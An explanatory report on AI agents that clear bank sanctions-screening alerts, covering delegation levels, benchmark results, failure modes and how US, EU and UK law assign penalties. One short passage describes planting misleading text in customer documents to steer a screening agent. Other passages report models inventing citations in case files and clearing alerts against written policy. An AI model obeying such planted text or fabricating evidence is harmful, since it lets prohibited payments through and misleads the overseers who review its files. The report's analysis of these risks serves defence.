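# Accountability when an AI system is itself the compliance control that fails

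## What changes when an AI system is the compliance control?

A compliance control is a step in a firm's process meant to prevent or detect a breach of law. In banks, some of the most heavily regulated controls belong to financial crime compliance, which aims to keep criminals and people under sanctions from moving money through the bank. Software has long done part of this work while people made the decisions. That is changing because vendors now sell AI agents, which use tools and make decisions to carry out a task over several steps without approval of each one. Such an agent can read a warning about a payment, look up the customer, conclude that nothing is wrong and close the file. If the conclusion is wrong, the bank may have no later check that would detect the error. It may also be unclear who is accountable for the breach: the bank, one of its managers, the company that sold the agent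 or the company that trained the model inside it.

### One payment through a bank

Before an American bank opens an account for a furniture importer, it runs "know your customer" (KYC) checks. In *$3 Billion and 28 Days*, a May 2026 podcast episode from the compliance vendor Global RADAR, its chief executive, Dominic Suszek, describes the routine at a small bank. An analyst reads the identity documents, checks for sanctions matches, reviews evidence of where the money comes from and gives the customer a risk rating. This takes about half an hour per customer.

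The importer now orders a payment of $40,000 to a supplier in Dubai. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, firms or places, and in the United States the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers and enforces them. Before the money leaves, the bank's software does sanctions screening by comparing the names in the payment with the government's lists. An Arabic or Russian name can have half a dozen spellings in Latin letters, so the software checks for similar names as well as identical ones. The supplier's director shares most of a name with a listed person, so the software holds the payment and raises an alert, a possible match that someone must clear or escalate.

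An analyst opens the alert and compares birth dates, nationalities and addresses. If they differ, the alert was a false match, so the analyst clears it and the payment goes out. If they agree, or if the analyst can't tell, the case goes to a senior colleague. On a true match the bank must freeze the money or refuse the payment, depending on the sanctions involved, and report to OFAC. A true match that gets through is a missed match. This can happen because the software never raises an alert or because whoever handles the alert clears it wrongly. AI can help with both raising and clearing alerts, as Suszek says, but the agents discussed here mostly clear them.

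Other controls track behaviour over weeks or months. Monitoring software might flag a customer who splits cash into small deposits to stay under a reporting threshold. Investigators then decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential notice to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, another Treasury body. The report gives law enforcement a lead, not proof. Monitoring would probably not flag a single ordinary-looking payment for furniture, because it checks for odd patterns and not for listed names.

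Banks organise the people behind these steps into three lines of defence. The first line is the business units that take on customers and process payments. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which set the rules and check that the business follows them. The third is internal audit, which tests the work of both and reports to the board. The lines are separate so that whoever makes a mistake is not the only one who can find it.

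### Four degrees of delegation

"The bank uses AI to clear alerts" can describe very different arrangements. Four are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do | If the system takes a true match for a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ranks | Sorts alerts by apparent risk | Decide every alert | An analyst still opens the alert, though later and perhaps in more of a hurry |
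| AI recommends | Gathers evidence and proposes to clear or escalate | Approve or reject every proposal | The analyst can catch the error by looking past the proposal |
| AI decides with sampled review | Clears or escalates by itself | Work the escalated cases and reopen a sample of the cleared ones | The payment goes out, and a reviewer finds it only if it falls in the sample |
| AI decides alone | Clears or escalates by itself | Work the escalated cases | The payment goes out and nobody looks again |

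The big change comes when the system moves from recommending to deciding. While it only recommends, a person must make a decision before its error can lead to a payment. Once it decides, review can still discover a breach but can no longer prevent one. Suszek proposes something close to sampled review for customer checks, with analysts working the cases the agent flagged and a sample of those it cleared.

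A bank can also hand more of the decision to an AI system without choosing to. The failures that Global RADAR's chief executive watches for include a "creep" away from human involvement in deployments that began with a person reviewing every output. An analyst who approves several hundred proposals a day, nearly all of them right, has a strong incentive to stop reading them closely. The AI then makes the decisions in practice, although officially it still only recommends.

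### What banks use and what vendors sell in 2026

AI agents are now common in finance, but it is much harder to establish how much they are allowed to do alone. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide. It found that 52% were adopting agents, made up of 29% that were still running pilots and only 23% that had got further.

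British figures show higher use of agents but very little autonomy. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth industry survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, 80% of firms in the survey had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

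By contrast, a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The 2% and 93% probably don't measure the same thing. Most likely, one survey counted almost any unsupervised step as autonomy, while the other counted only something close to full independence. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating claims of AI adoption with caution because there is no clear definition. The previous British survey, in 2024, also produced a figure of 2%, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms (The Stack, *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*), so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed since then.

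None of these numbers is specific to sanctions. According to a summary by Hawk, a vendor, a Chartis Research survey that appears to date from 2025 found that 16% of banks used AI operationally or at scale in sanctions screening, compared with 22% in monitoring for money laundering. Those figures include older machine learning as well as agents.

The products give a better idea of the degrees on offer. Nasdaq Verafin (2026), a large supplier of software for detecting financial crime, announced in June that more than 650 institutions had adopted its agents since their launch at the end of 2025. According to the company, its sanctions agent cuts the work of reviewing alerts by up to 90%. It planned to add an option in the third quarter that would let some of its agents close false alerts from start to finish, with each institution setting the level of human review for each workflow. Nasdaq Verafin's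 product page, *Agentic AI Workforce*, now offers that option as "fully-autonomous" work, alongside agents that prepare recommendations for a person to review. One product can therefore operate at three of the four degrees, depending on the bank's settings. The company does not say how many institutions have turned on the autonomous option.

Developers of the underlying models have also entered the market. On 5 May 2026 Anthropic released ten agents for financial work, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). One is a KYC screener that, according to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, assembles a customer's file, reviews the documents and packages escalations for compliance staff. Anthropic says users approve the work before anyone acts on it, which would mean the agent only recommends. But the agent can also run by itself on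 a nightly schedule, and if staff open only the files it escalates, it has in effect cleared the rest.

One bank's experience offers limited support for the marketing. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, credits agents with halving the time it takes to research alerts on fraud, sanctions and money laundering, but a person could still be making every decision. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects a similar arrangement in the near future, "bounded autonomy", in which agents work as supervised co-pilots inside human decision processes. That is plausible for trading, where fewer than a tenth of firms in the British survey expected agents to execute trades within a year. Alert clearing may become autonomous sooner, since the work is repetitive, the volume is enormous and vendors already sell the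 autonomous version.

### An example bank, and how its control fails

Suppose that a bank's screening software raises 1,000,000 alerts a year and that 100 of them are true matches. An agent handles them all. It escalates 95 of the true matches and wrongly clears the other 5. It clears the 999,900 false matches, all correctly. (A real agent would also escalate some false matches, and real screening software would fail to raise some alerts at all. The example leaves both out to keep the arithmetic simple.)

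A bank would want this agent for the labor it saves. If an analyst needed five minutes per alert, a figure assumed here only for scale, a million alerts would fill the working year of nearly 50 people. The most important measure of the agent's performance is the share of true matches it misses, here 5%, which a bank can learn only by testing for it. Overall accuracy is close to worthless as a measure. The agent is right 99.9995% of the time, but a program that cleared every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time and would miss all 100 true matches. Human analysts also miss some true matches, possibly more than the agent does.

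When an AI system makes an error, someone usually notices. A customer complains when a chatbot quotes the wrong fee, and a person who asked for a memo sends back a poor draft. But neither the sender nor the recipient is going to report the 5 missed matches, because the money arrived as both wanted. When a false match holds up a payment, the customer soon complains. The bank therefore hears about false matches all the time and about missed ones almost never, so a manager who adjusts the system in response to complaints will push it towards missing more.

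The errors aren't apparent from the files either. On Nasdaq Verafin's product page, FNBO's compliance officer praises the agents' documentation as "consistent across every case". That consistency helps anyone who later has to trace a decision, but it also means that the 5 wrong clearances come with the same neat reasoning as the 999,900 right ones. The officer adds that in the bank's quality checks, the agents identify every case that needs further review, but the checkers can count only the cases they themselves recognised as needing it.

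Reviewing a random sample is unlikely to catch the errors. The agent cleared 999,905 alerts, 5 of them wrongly, and a reviewer who reopens 10,000 at random has about a 5% chance of finding any of those errors.

Another bank in the payment chain may catch what the AI system misses if it screens the same names, and a government examiner may catch it by pulling the right file, but the bank controls neither check and can't rely on them. Suszek warns that a bank which deploys an agent without validating and monitoring it will first learn of a failure from the examiner, which he and his host call "the worst possible discovery path". The bank may also be losing later checks of its own. In *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) expect orchestrator agents, which direct other agents, to replace the sequence of separate customer checks. Separate checks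 are slow, but each one can catch what the one before it missed.

A tired analyst can misread one alert and get the next one right, but an agent that treats a certain spelling as a different name will probably do so every time. The 5 errors may well be 5 payments to the same listed company, and they will continue next year. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) makes the related point that when an agent takes unexpected actions in pursuit of an assigned goal, the resulting weaknesses can be hard to spot in real time and can compound while the agent goes on working. If hundreds of banks buy the same product, they may all have the same fault. The advantage of uniformity is that once somebody finds the fault, the bank can search its whole archive for clearances made in the same way, which is much harder with the judgements of 50 different people.

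### Who should have acted, who must explain, who pays

Suppose the furniture supplier in Dubai was one of the 5. This raises three questions that people often confuse. Responsibility is about who should have acted to stop the payment. Accountability is about who must explain to the regulator, the board or a court what happened and why. Liability is about who pays the penalty or damages.

The party that is liable for a failure may not be the one that has to explain it or the one that caused it. The bank can be liable even if nobody in it was careless, because US sanctions law allows civil penalties without fault (strict liability). A compliance manager may have to account for a system that someone else chose. A vendor may have caused the error but owe the regulator no explanation. In practice, the agent itself can't be held liable or accountable, since it holds no licence and has no money.

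That leaves five parties, and each controlled something different:

- The deploying firm, here the bank, chose to use the agent and set how far it could act alone.
- Its managers approved that choice, and decided how much testing and staff to pay for.
- The reviewers approved the agent's proposals or reopened its cleared files, if the bank had kept any reviewers.
- The vendor designed the product, connected it to the bank's data and described what it could do.
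- The developer trained the underlying AI model, and may have changed it since the bank last ran its tests.

Each can blame another with some justification. The reviewer never saw the file, the manager relied on the vendor's figures, the vendor let the bank set the level of review, and the developer sold a general model and may never have heard of the supplier in Dubai. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that banks need to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

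Even so, many firms would struggle to explain the system. 凤凰网 reports that in the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors also disagree about who should be accountable when AI is involved. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the most common answer among regulators, at 38%, was that primary responsibility lies with the regulated firm. Only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case (35% and 39%), and more than a fifth of each group favoured sharing accountability, compared with 9% of regulators. A bank may therefore buy an AI agent believing that the vendor will share the blame, while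 its regulator expects the bank to bear it.

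## How well do AI systems screen, and how do they fail?

On public tests, language models (the kind of AI inside today's agents) are much better than older software at telling innocent customers from listed ones. But in two public tests from 2026, they also wrongly cleared between under 1% and about 9% of the people who were on a list, depending on the model. These tests used prepared name pairs and invented customers. Little is public about how well the products banks actually use perform, except what vendors choose to publish.

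### From exact match to context

Suppose a sanctions list names the director of the furniture supplier as Abd al-Rahman Haddad (an invented person), and the payment names him as Abdurrahman Haddad. "Abdurrahman" is the usual Turkish spelling of the same Arabic given name. Exact matching, the simplest method, compares the names character by character, finds a difference and raises no alert.

Banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two names are. One common measure, edit distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. Changing "abd al-rahman haddad" to "abdurrahman haddad" means replacing the four characters between "abd" and "rahman" with "ur", which takes two substitutions and two deletions. The longer name has 20 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. The bank also sets a threshold, the lowest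 similarity that raises an alert. At a threshold of 80 the software holds the payment, and at 85 it lets the payment through.

A low threshold also stops people with different names. Abd al-Rahim is a different name, but "abd al-rahim haddad" is only three edits from the list entry, which makes it 85% similar. A stranger with that name scores higher than the listed director, so any threshold that catches the director also stops the stranger. Other fuzzy methods fix particular problems, but none uses any information about Arabic names. Some sort the words first, so that the reversed order of "Haddad Abdurrahman" doesn't lower its score, and some give more weight to the opening letters.

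A language model learns about names from its training text and can also read the rest of a record. It may recognise that Abdurrahman is a spelling of Abd al-Rahman and that Abd al-Rahim is a different name, then compare birth dates and nationalities. OpenSanctions maintains an open database of sanctioned and politically exposed people, and uses language models to find duplicate records in it. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes two Austrian records for deputy members of municipal councils, one in Schlins and one in Schruns. The older software scored the records 97% similar, but the model correctly kept them apart because Schlins and Schruns are different villages. However, models have also had trouble recognising that a defence minister can later become prime minister.

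### The Federal Reserve test

Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board compared the old and new methods in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each in turn with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant of the same name ("Havin Bank Ltd" for "Havin Bank Limited") and a near miss ("Haven Banking Co."). This produced 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped to write the variants and near misses, which the researchers reviewed.

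Every method scored every pair from 0 to 100. The language models were a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Amazon's Nova. They were compared with four standard fuzzy methods and a fifth, the weighted ratio, which picks among several measures according to the length of the names. The weighted ratio had an extra advantage because abbreviations such as "ltd" and "rd" were expanded first. Errors were counted at thresholds from 80 to 95.

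On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the weighted ratio, an older method, and found 11% more true ones. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false matches and also found 11% more true ones.

The gain in detection depends heavily on the baseline. It was 40% over ordinary fuzzy matching on uncleaned text, but expanding the abbreviations reduced it to about 17%, so a bank could get much of the improvement without AI. False matches were lower than under every baseline.

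The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed their results. Allen and Hatfield treat this as an advantage, and it is one for day-to-day tuning. But it probably also means a bank can't recover missed matches by lowering the threshold, as it can with fuzzy-matching software, because a match the model wrongly rejected may have scored near 0.

The language models were very slow. The larger ones took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which the fuzzy methods finished in seven thousandths of a second. Comparing one customer with 7,000 list entries, one after another, would take a larger model nearly an hour. Allen and Hatfield therefore use a cascade, in which exact and fuzzy matching settle the easy pairs and only those with a fuzzy score between 45 and 98 go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and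 choosing the fastest models halved it again. Speed matters much less for an agent that only clears alerts. At half a second each, a million alerts a year would take about six days of computing.

The test leaves out most of what makes live screening hard. Allen and Hatfield excluded the names of individuals because the lists contain so many transliterations of them, so the test did not include the Abdurrahman problem. All ten countries in the sample use the Roman alphabet, although the most common origin languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The software received ready-made pairs to compare, whereas a bank must first find the right entry among thousands. Nothing in the test could become outdated, break or change. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues more generally that banks need evidence about the whole deployed system under realistic and changing conditions,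 not only about the model inside it.

### Why a high average can hide missed matches

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources. OpenSanctions analysts judged two thirds of the pairs, and the rest followed automatically from those judgements. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. A perfect score is 100. The table shows the F1 score with the two kinds of error, and its last column is calculated from the published results.

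| Method | F1 score | True matches missed, per 1,000 | False matches, per 1,000 pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "match" every time | 87.0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| OpenSanctions' older rule-based software | 91.3 | 6 | about 610 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 80 | about 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5 | 40 | about 30 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 13 | about 55 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 9 | about 40 |

A program that labels every pair a match scores 87, because 77% of the pairs are true matches. Among the actual screening methods, the rule-based software has the lowest score but misses the fewest listed people. OpenSanctions tuned it that way because it preferred extra work for analysts to a missed match. Claude Opus 4.5 scores four points higher than the rule-based software but misses 13 times as many listed people.

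At these rates, if the example bank screened its million alerts and 100 true matches with GPT-4o, it would miss 1 true match and escalate about 40,000 false ones. With Opus 4.5, it would miss 8 and escalate about 30,000. Real alerts would differ from these pairs, so the numbers only show the scale. At five minutes per alert, choosing Opus would save the bank about half of one person's working year but miss 7 more true matches, a tradeoff that the F1 scores don't show.

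When true matches are rare, an escalation is also less likely to be one. In the test, 99 of every 100 pairs that GPT-4o called a match were true matches. In the example bank, only about 1 in 400 would be, if the model made errors at the same rates. Analysts who find no match in 399 of every 400 escalations will start to assume that each new one is a false alarm.

### Tests of agents and alert clearing

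Time saved is the easiest thing to measure about compliance agents, and some studies measure only that. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype built with a Danish start-up and run on 816,227 trades in digital collectibles. The prototype turned alerts into finished case files in under a minute each, compared with an industry benchmark of about two hours. Compliance staff who reviewed the output found the reports useful. But the study was meant to test the system's design, not the accuracy of its detection. The paper also reports that the prototype escalated few cases at the risk threshold used. That could mean that the trades were clean or that the agent missed suspicious ones.

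Average scores can also make an agent look better than it is. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tested an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person and gives a risk score from 0 to 1. Prolific computer scientists averaged at most 0.03, and people on OFAC's sanctions list averaged 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. Sanctioned people are easier to identify because a search for them will usually turn up the sanctions. People on regulators' watchlists, who may have been fined or banned from an industry, were a harder group and averaged less than 0.2.

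When researchers do count missed cases, the results are mixed. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tested the sorting of money-laundering alerts on synthetic data. Its best system, a language model with retrieved evidence and several automatic checks, caught 75% of the suspicious alerts, slightly fewer than the 78% caught by a crude rule. But 53% of the AI system's escalations were right, compared with 18% of the rule's, so it made much better use of investigators' time.

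Even a strong recent model can miss most of the relevant transfers in a case. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few starting clues in 24 real cryptocurrency cases and asked it to trace the money. In the median case, 95% of the transfers it reported were relevant, and it found 66% of the relevant transfers. In the three largest cases it found less than 2%. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, it reported 2,085 transfers out of 199,518, and 94% of those it reported were relevant. A reviewer who checked only the reported transfers would have thought the work excellent, because that check would not show how many were missing. The benchmark capped each investigation at 50 rounds of queries, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

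*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the closest public test of how well AI clears sanctions alerts. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, created 12,200 synthetic customers, including 1,200 people on sanctions lists, often with altered spellings or slightly wrong birth dates. Fuzzy-matching software raised the alerts, and three models that a bank can run on its own computers cleared or escalated them under a written policy. The models wrongly cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who reached them. They escalated 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that cleared only customers with a conflicting birth date.

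At first the models appeared about as safe as the rule, which had also missed some people. Huyut then traced the rule's misses to a mistake in the test data, which gave 21 listed customers dates that really did conflict. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, and no model came within the safety margin Huyut had set in advance. Huyut suggests leaving the dates to ordinary software and asking the model only about the name, but hasn't tested this.

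None of this work covers the commercial products that banks buy. Smith and colleagues observe that before their dataset, almost all testing of sanctions matching took place inside vendors' laboratories. Chernakov and colleagues call the main commercial customer-screening tools black boxes. The figures from Nasdaq Verafin and its customer FNBO measure labour saved, not missed matches.

### How the controls fail

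A **missed match** often happens because the matching software raises no alert for the AI to review. In Huyut's test, the fuzzy-matching software, with its threshold at 85, raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people. It missed 31% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, and adding a second search method that compares names by learned patterns reduced this only to 26%. The language models then missed another 17 to 25 people, for different reasons. DeepSeek's model treated small errors in a birth date as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Google's Gemma mostly failed by treating reordered or mistyped names as different names. When Alibaba's Qwen missed a match, it had usually judged the name and date correctly but cleared the alert anyway.

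A change of script can also cause misses. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, one small Qwen model recognised 35% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. It still rejected nearly all the false pairs, so a bank monitoring only false matches would have missed the problem. Adding a fixed amount to the model's score for "yes" recovered most of the lost accuracy. The model had much of the information it needed, but its threshold for confirming a match was too high. The models tested were small ones from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest current models probably do better.

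A **stale list or broken data feed** can make even a good model miss sanctioned people. Screening software works from a copy of the sanctions list, so if an update fails, a person added yesterday produces no alert, just like an innocent customer. In a harmless case, Huyut could not download the US list on the day of the experiment and reported using only the British and EU lists. A bank's overnight job may continue after such a failure without reporting it, and an agent that clears alerts can't detect alerts that were never generated. Regulators have penalised real cases, but Allen and Hatfield, Smith and colleagues, and Huyut all used lists fixed in advance, so their tests don't measure how often this happens.

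A **changed model version** can invalidate a bank's earlier testing. In Smith and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 missed twice as many true matches as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the same instructions, although Opus 4.5 is newer and generally stronger. A vendor might reasonably have announced this switch as an upgrade. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the software around a model, without changing the model itself, also alters how well it complies with banking conduct rules.

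A model's behaviour can vary even when nobody has chosen a new version. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) report in *LLM Output Drift* that in September 2025 Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's answers to faulty compiled code. In their own tests on financial tasks, with deliberate randomness turned off, one large open model gave consistent output in only 12.5% of runs, while two small models were consistent every time. They made only 16 runs per condition and counted a difference in wording as a failure even if the substance was the same. Still, a bank that needs to reproduce a decision for an examiner may be unable to.

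**Misleading text in a customer's documents** can steer an AI agent's conclusion, because the bank's instructions and the customer's evidence both reach the language model as text, and the model may not keep them apart. A human reader would ignore a passage meant to steer the agent, or never see it. OpenSanctions predicts that someone will eventually plant such a passage in an official biography on a government website. Analysts also fall for false documents, but wording that works on one agent may work at every bank that uses the same agent.

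**Invented facts in a case file** are better documented. When Torres and colleagues had a language model write its reasons from the alert alone, 38% of its citations pointed to evidence that did not exist. The rate of wrong figures or dates was 11%, and the rate of invented policy was 14%. Supplying the model with evidence and checking its output automatically cut the three rates to 2%, 3% and 2%. Such checks would still miss some failures, because a file can be accurate and end in the wrong decision. This happened in 17 of the 24 misses by Qwen's model that remained after Huyut removed the faulty test customers, and a reviewer who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong with them.

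Many banks are likely to make the **same error** if they use the same model with similar instructions. The best measurements of this come from forecasting, which is a different task from screening. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different developers may help only to a limited extent, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But Huyut's three models failed for different reasons, which suggests that in screening a second model could catch some of what the first one missed. Two banks in a payment chain don't get this benefit if they use the same agent. If the furniture importer's bank clears Abdurrahman Haddad because its agent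 reads the name as a different one, the next bank's agent will probably clear him too.

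## How does the law assign fault when screening misses a prohibited payment?

Whether a bank is at fault for paying Abdurrahman Haddad depends on which law applies. Under American civil sanctions law, the payment alone makes the bank liable, and the quality of its AI can affect only the size of the penalty. In the European Union, a bank isn't liable if it had no good reason to suspect the payment was prohibited. American anti-money-laundering law mainly requires an adequate programme, and even an adequate programme misses some prohibited payments. A large bank can be subject to all of these rules for the same AI agent.

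### What the authorities must show

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions regulation. In the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, the criminal penalty applies to people who act "willfully", but the civil penalty has no such condition. To impose a civil penalty, OFAC therefore has to show only that the bank made a prohibited payment, not that anyone knew or was careless. A bank can't escape that liability by proving that its AI agent was better than the analysts it replaced.

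A few American prohibitions include a knowledge test, but the ban on paying a listed person does not. For example, sending goods to a third country breaches the Iran rules only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the goods were meant for Iran.

EU asset freezes allow a defence based on lack of knowledge. Article 2 of Regulation 269/2014, for example, freezes the assets of people and firms listed over Russia's actions against Ukraine and forbids anyone to make funds available to them. But under Article 10, anyone who breaches the regulation is not liable if they "did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect" that they were doing so.

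Nobody at the bank knew who Haddad was, so the dispute would be over whether the bank had reasonable cause to suspect it. The bank would have a decent argument if it had tested its agent thoroughly and the payment carried only a name, but a much weaker one if its own files held a matching birth date and nationality. An agent could easily miss a match even with those details on file, as one model's errors in Huyut's test showed. The bank would also struggle if it had kept using the agent after tests showed that the agent missed Turkish spellings. Skipping the tests probably wouldn't help, because the standard covers what the bank should have suspected as well as what it did suspect.

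Article 10 also covers the opposite mistake. A bank that freezes an innocent customer's money in good faith is liable only if it was negligent.

Britain used to apply much the same test as the EU but has moved closer to the American one. Its bans on paying listed people still refer to what the payer knew or had reasonable cause to suspect. Since 15 June 2022, however, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, has been able to ignore that condition when it imposes a civil penalty. Parliament made the change by amending section 146 of the Policing and Crime Act 2017 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. OFSI must still be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a breach occurred, and criminal prosecutors must still prove knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

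| Law | What makes the bank liable | What good AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions, civil | The prohibited payment | The penalty |
| UK sanctions, civil | The prohibited payment | Whether OFSI imposes a penalty, and how much |
| EU asset freezes | The payment, unless the bank neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect | Liability itself |
| US anti-money-laundering programme rules | An inadequate programme | Whether the programme is adequate |

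### How OFAC decides on a penalty

OFAC can fine a bank for breaching American sanctions, but its Enforcement Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also allow it to close the case without action, send a cautionary letter or record a violation without a penalty. Any penalty starts from a base amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the bank reported the breach first.

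OFAC decides whether a case is egregious, meaning particularly serious, using a list of General Factors that also guides the rest of its decision. It gives the most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct. It also gives heavy weight to the harm done to the sanctions programme and to the firm's size, sophistication and record. Other factors include the firm's compliance programme, the fixes it made after the breach and its cooperation with OFAC.

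OFAC wrote these factors with human staff in mind, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation. A company's awareness mainly means what its supervisors and managers knew. An agent is neither a supervisor nor a manager, so what it read in Haddad's file probably doesn't count as the bank's actual knowledge. But OFAC also considers what managers had reason to know from readily available information, which includes the agent's case files. It also considers whether the firm set up a process to shield itself from knowledge or had a legitimate purpose for it. Saving labour is a legitimate purpose, but a bank that stopped sampling its agent's clearances after some bad results would find that decision harder to justify.

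The scale of an agent's work can count for and against the bank. OFAC compares the number of violations with the firm's total volume, and 5 prohibited payments among a million alerts is a tiny share. But it also distinguishes isolated breaches from patterns, and 5 payments that an agent cleared for the same wrong reason look like a pattern.

A bank makes a voluntary self-disclosure when it reports its breach to OFAC before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers it. The bank also loses credit for disclosing if an agency has already discovered a "substantially similar" violation, meaning one from the same series or pattern. This is a particular risk with an agent that repeats its mistakes. If the next bank in the chain catches one of the five payments, blocks it and files the legally required report, the first bank can no longer get credit for disclosing that payment, and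 it probably can't for the other four either. This applies even if the first bank didn't know about the other bank's report.

### Five payments of $150,000

The table applies the four base penalties in the guidelines to the example bank's 5 missed matches, assuming each was a payment of $150,000 rather than the $40,000 the furniture importer sent. Its last column assumes the fault continues for ten years at the same rate.

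| Case | Base penalty for each payment | 5 payments (one year) | 50 payments (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Half the payment: $75,000 | $375,000 | $3,750,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Amount set by a schedule: $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Half the legal maximum: $188,850 | $944,250 | $9,442,500 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | The legal maximum: $377,700 | $1,888,500 | $18,885,000 |

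The schedule sets a base penalty for each range of payment amounts. The importer's $40,000 would fall in the range with a $50,000 penalty. A payment of at least $100,000 but less than $200,000 has a base penalty of $200,000, which is more than the payment itself. For payments of $200,000 or more, the base penalty is $377,700. This is also the cap on the base penalty in a non-egregious case, and the cap is halved if the bank disclosed the breach.

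Under IEEPA, the maximum penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the payment, whichever is greater. For a $150,000 payment, twice the value is $300,000, so the fixed maximum applies. That maximum would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025 (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) lists OFAC's penalties among those affected.

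The law under which OFAC lists someone can affect the penalty more than anything the bank did. If OFAC had listed Haddad under the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, the maximum penalty would be $1,876,699 per violation, and the maximum for 5 payments would rise from about $1.9 million to $9.4 million.

For these payments, reporting first lowers the starting penalty slightly more than avoiding a finding that the case is egregious does. The penalty starts at $944,250 for an egregious case that the bank disclosed, and at $1,000,000 for an ordinary case that it didn't. A bank can only report what it has found, so finding missed matches is probably the most direct way good oversight reduces the penalty under strict liability.

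OFAC can then adjust the base amount. Substantial cooperation generally reduces it by 25% to 40% when the bank didn't self-disclose, and a first violation can reduce it by up to another 25%. Similar violations in one case count as a single first violation, which helps a bank whose agent repeated one mistake. If OFAC applied both maximum reductions to the original base, $1,000,000 would fall to $350,000. In a March 2026 settlement with the online broker TradeStation, OFAC (2026) accepted half the base amount, although it also found aggravating factors.

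### How a silent fault adds up

In April 2024, Congress extended the limitation period for civil penalties under IEEPA from five years to ten, which made long-running faults much more expensive. The period starts with the violation, not with its discovery. The change didn't revive violations for which the five-year limit had already expired, so OFAC can currently go back only to 24 April 2019. From April 2029, it will be able to go back the full ten years.

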